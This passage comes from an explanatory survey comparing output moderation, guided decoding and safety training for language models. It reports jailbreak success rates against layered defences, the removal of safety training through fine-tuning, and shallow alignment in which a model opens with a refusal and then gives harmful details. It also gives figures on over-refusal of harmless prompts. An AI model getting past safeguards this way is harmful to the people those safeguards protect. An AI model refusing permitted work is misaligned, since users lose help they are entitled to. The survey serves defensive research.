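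In the A and B example, V is 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. Let the reward be 1 for a safe output and 0 for an unsafe one, with λ = 2. A safe output then has a weight of e², or 7.39, and an unsafe one a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.1 × 7.39 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.64 after A and 6.75 after B. The decoder therefore gives A a probability of 1.64 / (1.64 + 6.75), or about 0.20.

| Method | Probability of starting with A | Unsafe outputs |
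|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 50% |
| Ideal reinforcement learning, λ = 2 | 0.20 | 12% |
| Decoder using soft values, λ = 2 | 0.20 | 12% |
| Decoder tilting each token by V, λ = 2 | 0.17 | 10% |
| Exact conditional distribution | 0.10 | 0% |

Tilting each token by V gives a different result because the decoder trades off safety against KL divergence separately at each token. Mudgal and colleagues, who proposed this method, note that their objective is more restrictive than the one used in training, which applies to the whole output.

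The ideal trained model still produces unsafe outputs because the reward only makes them less likely. In the example, λ would have to be about 13.8 to reduce them to one in a million. As λ grows, the trained model's target approaches the exact conditional distribution, which is also the target of an ideal decoder and of a filter that resamples.

Researchers sometimes use this equivalence to avoid training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates a trained model by sampling 8,192 responses to each prompt and reweighting them with the exponential formula. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that guidance and reinforcement learning also lead to the same ideal sampler for image generators, but obtain the required values differently.

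The equivalence also holds when the classifier is wrong. If it gives a harmful answer the full reward, both training and decoding make that answer more likely. In practice, training only approximates its target.

### Costs and flexibility

Training takes a lot of computing, but only once, and the trained model then writes answers at its normal speed. A guide adds computing to every answer, so training is likely to be cheaper for a service that applies one rule to millions of answers a day.

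Decoding-time constraints are more convenient than training when the rule varies. A hospital and a school might use the same model with different rules about sexual content, each with its own guide or threshold, while training would require two versions of the model. Mudgal and colleagues showed that an operator can also combine guides for several goals without more training. Einbinder and colleagues add that developers must repeat fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) whenever the goal or the base model changes, and that fine-tuning can reduce the model's general abilities. An operator can switch off a faulty guide immediately, but undoing a harmful side effect of training may require going back to an older version of the model.

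A guide still depends partly on the model, however. Mudgal and colleagues found that a guide trained for one base model also helped with another. But the safety value changes if the new model refuses more often or has learned different facts, so an operator who keeps the old guide should at least recalibrate its threshold.

Output moderation also requires less access to the model than decoding-time constraints do. A filter can work with text alone, so a company can use one even when it reaches the model only through another company's service. A decoding method needs control over token selection, and such services rarely give full control.

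### How well safety training holds up

Safety training stays in a model's weights after someone downloads it, but the protection can be weak.

Sharma and colleagues measured how much each layer of their defence contributed by running a random 10% of the attack prompts from their programme against different versions of the system.

| System | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | 16% |
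| Model with safety training | 14% |
| Safety training and prompt classifier | 2% |
| Safety training, prompt and output classifiers | 0.5% |

Safety training alone stopped very few attacks. The attackers had written these prompts to get past the complete system, often by making a question sound harmless, so the sample may underestimate how well training works against cruder requests. But in a separate set of automated attacks, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with safety training alone, compared with less than 5% when the improved classifiers were added.

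Fine-tuning can also compromise the safety of aligned models even when users do not intend it to, according to the title of a study by Qi and colleagues that Einbinder and colleagues cite. People also remove safety training deliberately, as in the publicly available "uncensored" variant that Hu and colleagues used in contrastive decoding to try to protect the original model.

Safety training may also be shallow, mainly affecting how an answer begins. A model might reliably open with a refusal but still give harmful details once it is past the opening. The Molotov cocktail example fits this pattern, though it is a single case.

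Some decoding methods also depend on the opening of the answer. Chiniya and colleagues compare each prompt with ten safe and ten unsafe examples, using the gradients that the replies "Sure" and "Sorry" produce in the model. If the prompt resembles the unsafe examples, the decoder starts the answer with "Sorry, I can't" and lets the model continue. The check adds 13 to 18 milliseconds before the first token. For the prompts it flags, the method guarantees only the opening words, whatever the sampling settings. On ToxicChat, it failed to flag 27% of the harmful prompts.

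The method also shows how false interventions add up. It wrongly flagged only 2.5% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts, but because it only adds refusals, users would presumably still get most of the models' own refusals, which affected 15.5% of these prompts under greedy decoding.

### Combining the approaches

Safety training makes the other methods more reliable and means they need less computation. InferenceGuard, for example, performed better on the safety-trained Beaver than on Alpaca. If safety training raises the share of safe drafts on some prompt from 30% to 75%, a filter that resamples needs an average of 1.3 drafts instead of 3.3. Safety training also tightens Einbinder and colleagues' limit on false interventions.

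Decoding methods in turn prevent some of the harmful responses that remain after training. Hu and colleagues reduced harmful responses from an instruction-trained model by almost two thirds, and Einbinder and colleagues' filter also improved models that already had such training.

Zhao and colleagues came closest to comparing training with decoding directly. In one experiment, they trained the small model Qwen3-4B with Qwen3Guard as a source of reward. In another, they combined the original model with streaming Qwen3Guard and CARE's rollback. The original model's scores are identical in both experiments, so they appear to use the same test, which contains 2,000 harmful prompts. The table gives the share of responses that two other models, Qwen3-235B and WildGuard, judged safe.

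| Version of Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B | WildGuard | Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | WildGuard, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 47.5% | 64.7% | 43.8% | 59.0% |
| Trained for safety only | 99.7% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Trained for safety and helpfulness | 86.5% | 98.1% | 83.4% | 97.4% |
| Streaming guard with rollback | 85.7% | 95.7% | 72.0% | 88.9% |

The model trained only for safety scored best by refusing 96.6% of requests, or 95.2% when it reasoned first. To prevent this, the researchers changed the reward so that unsafe answers scored at most −10, refusals scored at most −5, and other answers were scored for helpfulness. Refusals fell to about 5% or 6% because the model learned to give safe answers instead. For example, when asked how a character in a thriller might stage a fatal fall, it discussed motive and suspense without explaining how to stage the fall.

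This model and the streaming guard were about equally safe without reasoning, but the trained model was clearly safer with it. However, the training prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts, which favours the trained model. With reasoning, training also lowered the model's score on a set of difficult science questions from 55.9% to 51.2%, a loss that a guard with rollback would probably avoid on harmless questions. Qwen3-235B is not an independent judge, since an earlier version of it helped label Qwen3Guard's training data.

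Qwen3-4B is far smaller and older than the models most people use now. None of these studies compares moderation, guided decoding and training on a current frontier model, with the same classifier and attackers who adapt to each defence. The figures in the table below come from different models, prompts and definitions, so they can't be used to rank the approaches.

| | Output moderation | Decoding-time constraints | Training |
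|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest guarantee | Users never see text the classifier rejects, if the filter holds it until the check is done | Exact for some formal rules; otherwise limited by the classifier | None for a single answer |
| Access needed | The text; a probe also needs the model's activations | Control of token choice, and often hidden states | The weights, and computing power for training |
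| Cost per answer | 23.7% more computing in Anthropic's 2025 system, much less in its successor | Scores for candidate tokens or passages, or several drafts | None |
| False interventions | At most 0.05% of ordinary traffic in Anthropic's 2026 system | Adjustable; Einbinder and colleagues' filter changed about 45% of safe answers to remove over half of the harmful ones | Models tested by Chiniya and colleagues refused 58% of harmless XSTest questions |
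| Robustness | One high-risk vulnerability in about 1,700 hours of paid attacks | Few adaptive tests; one attack succeeded against BarrierSteer 53% of the time | 86% of automated attacks succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers |
| Open weights | Anyone running a copy can leave it out | Anyone running a copy can leave it out | Stays in the copy until further training removes it |
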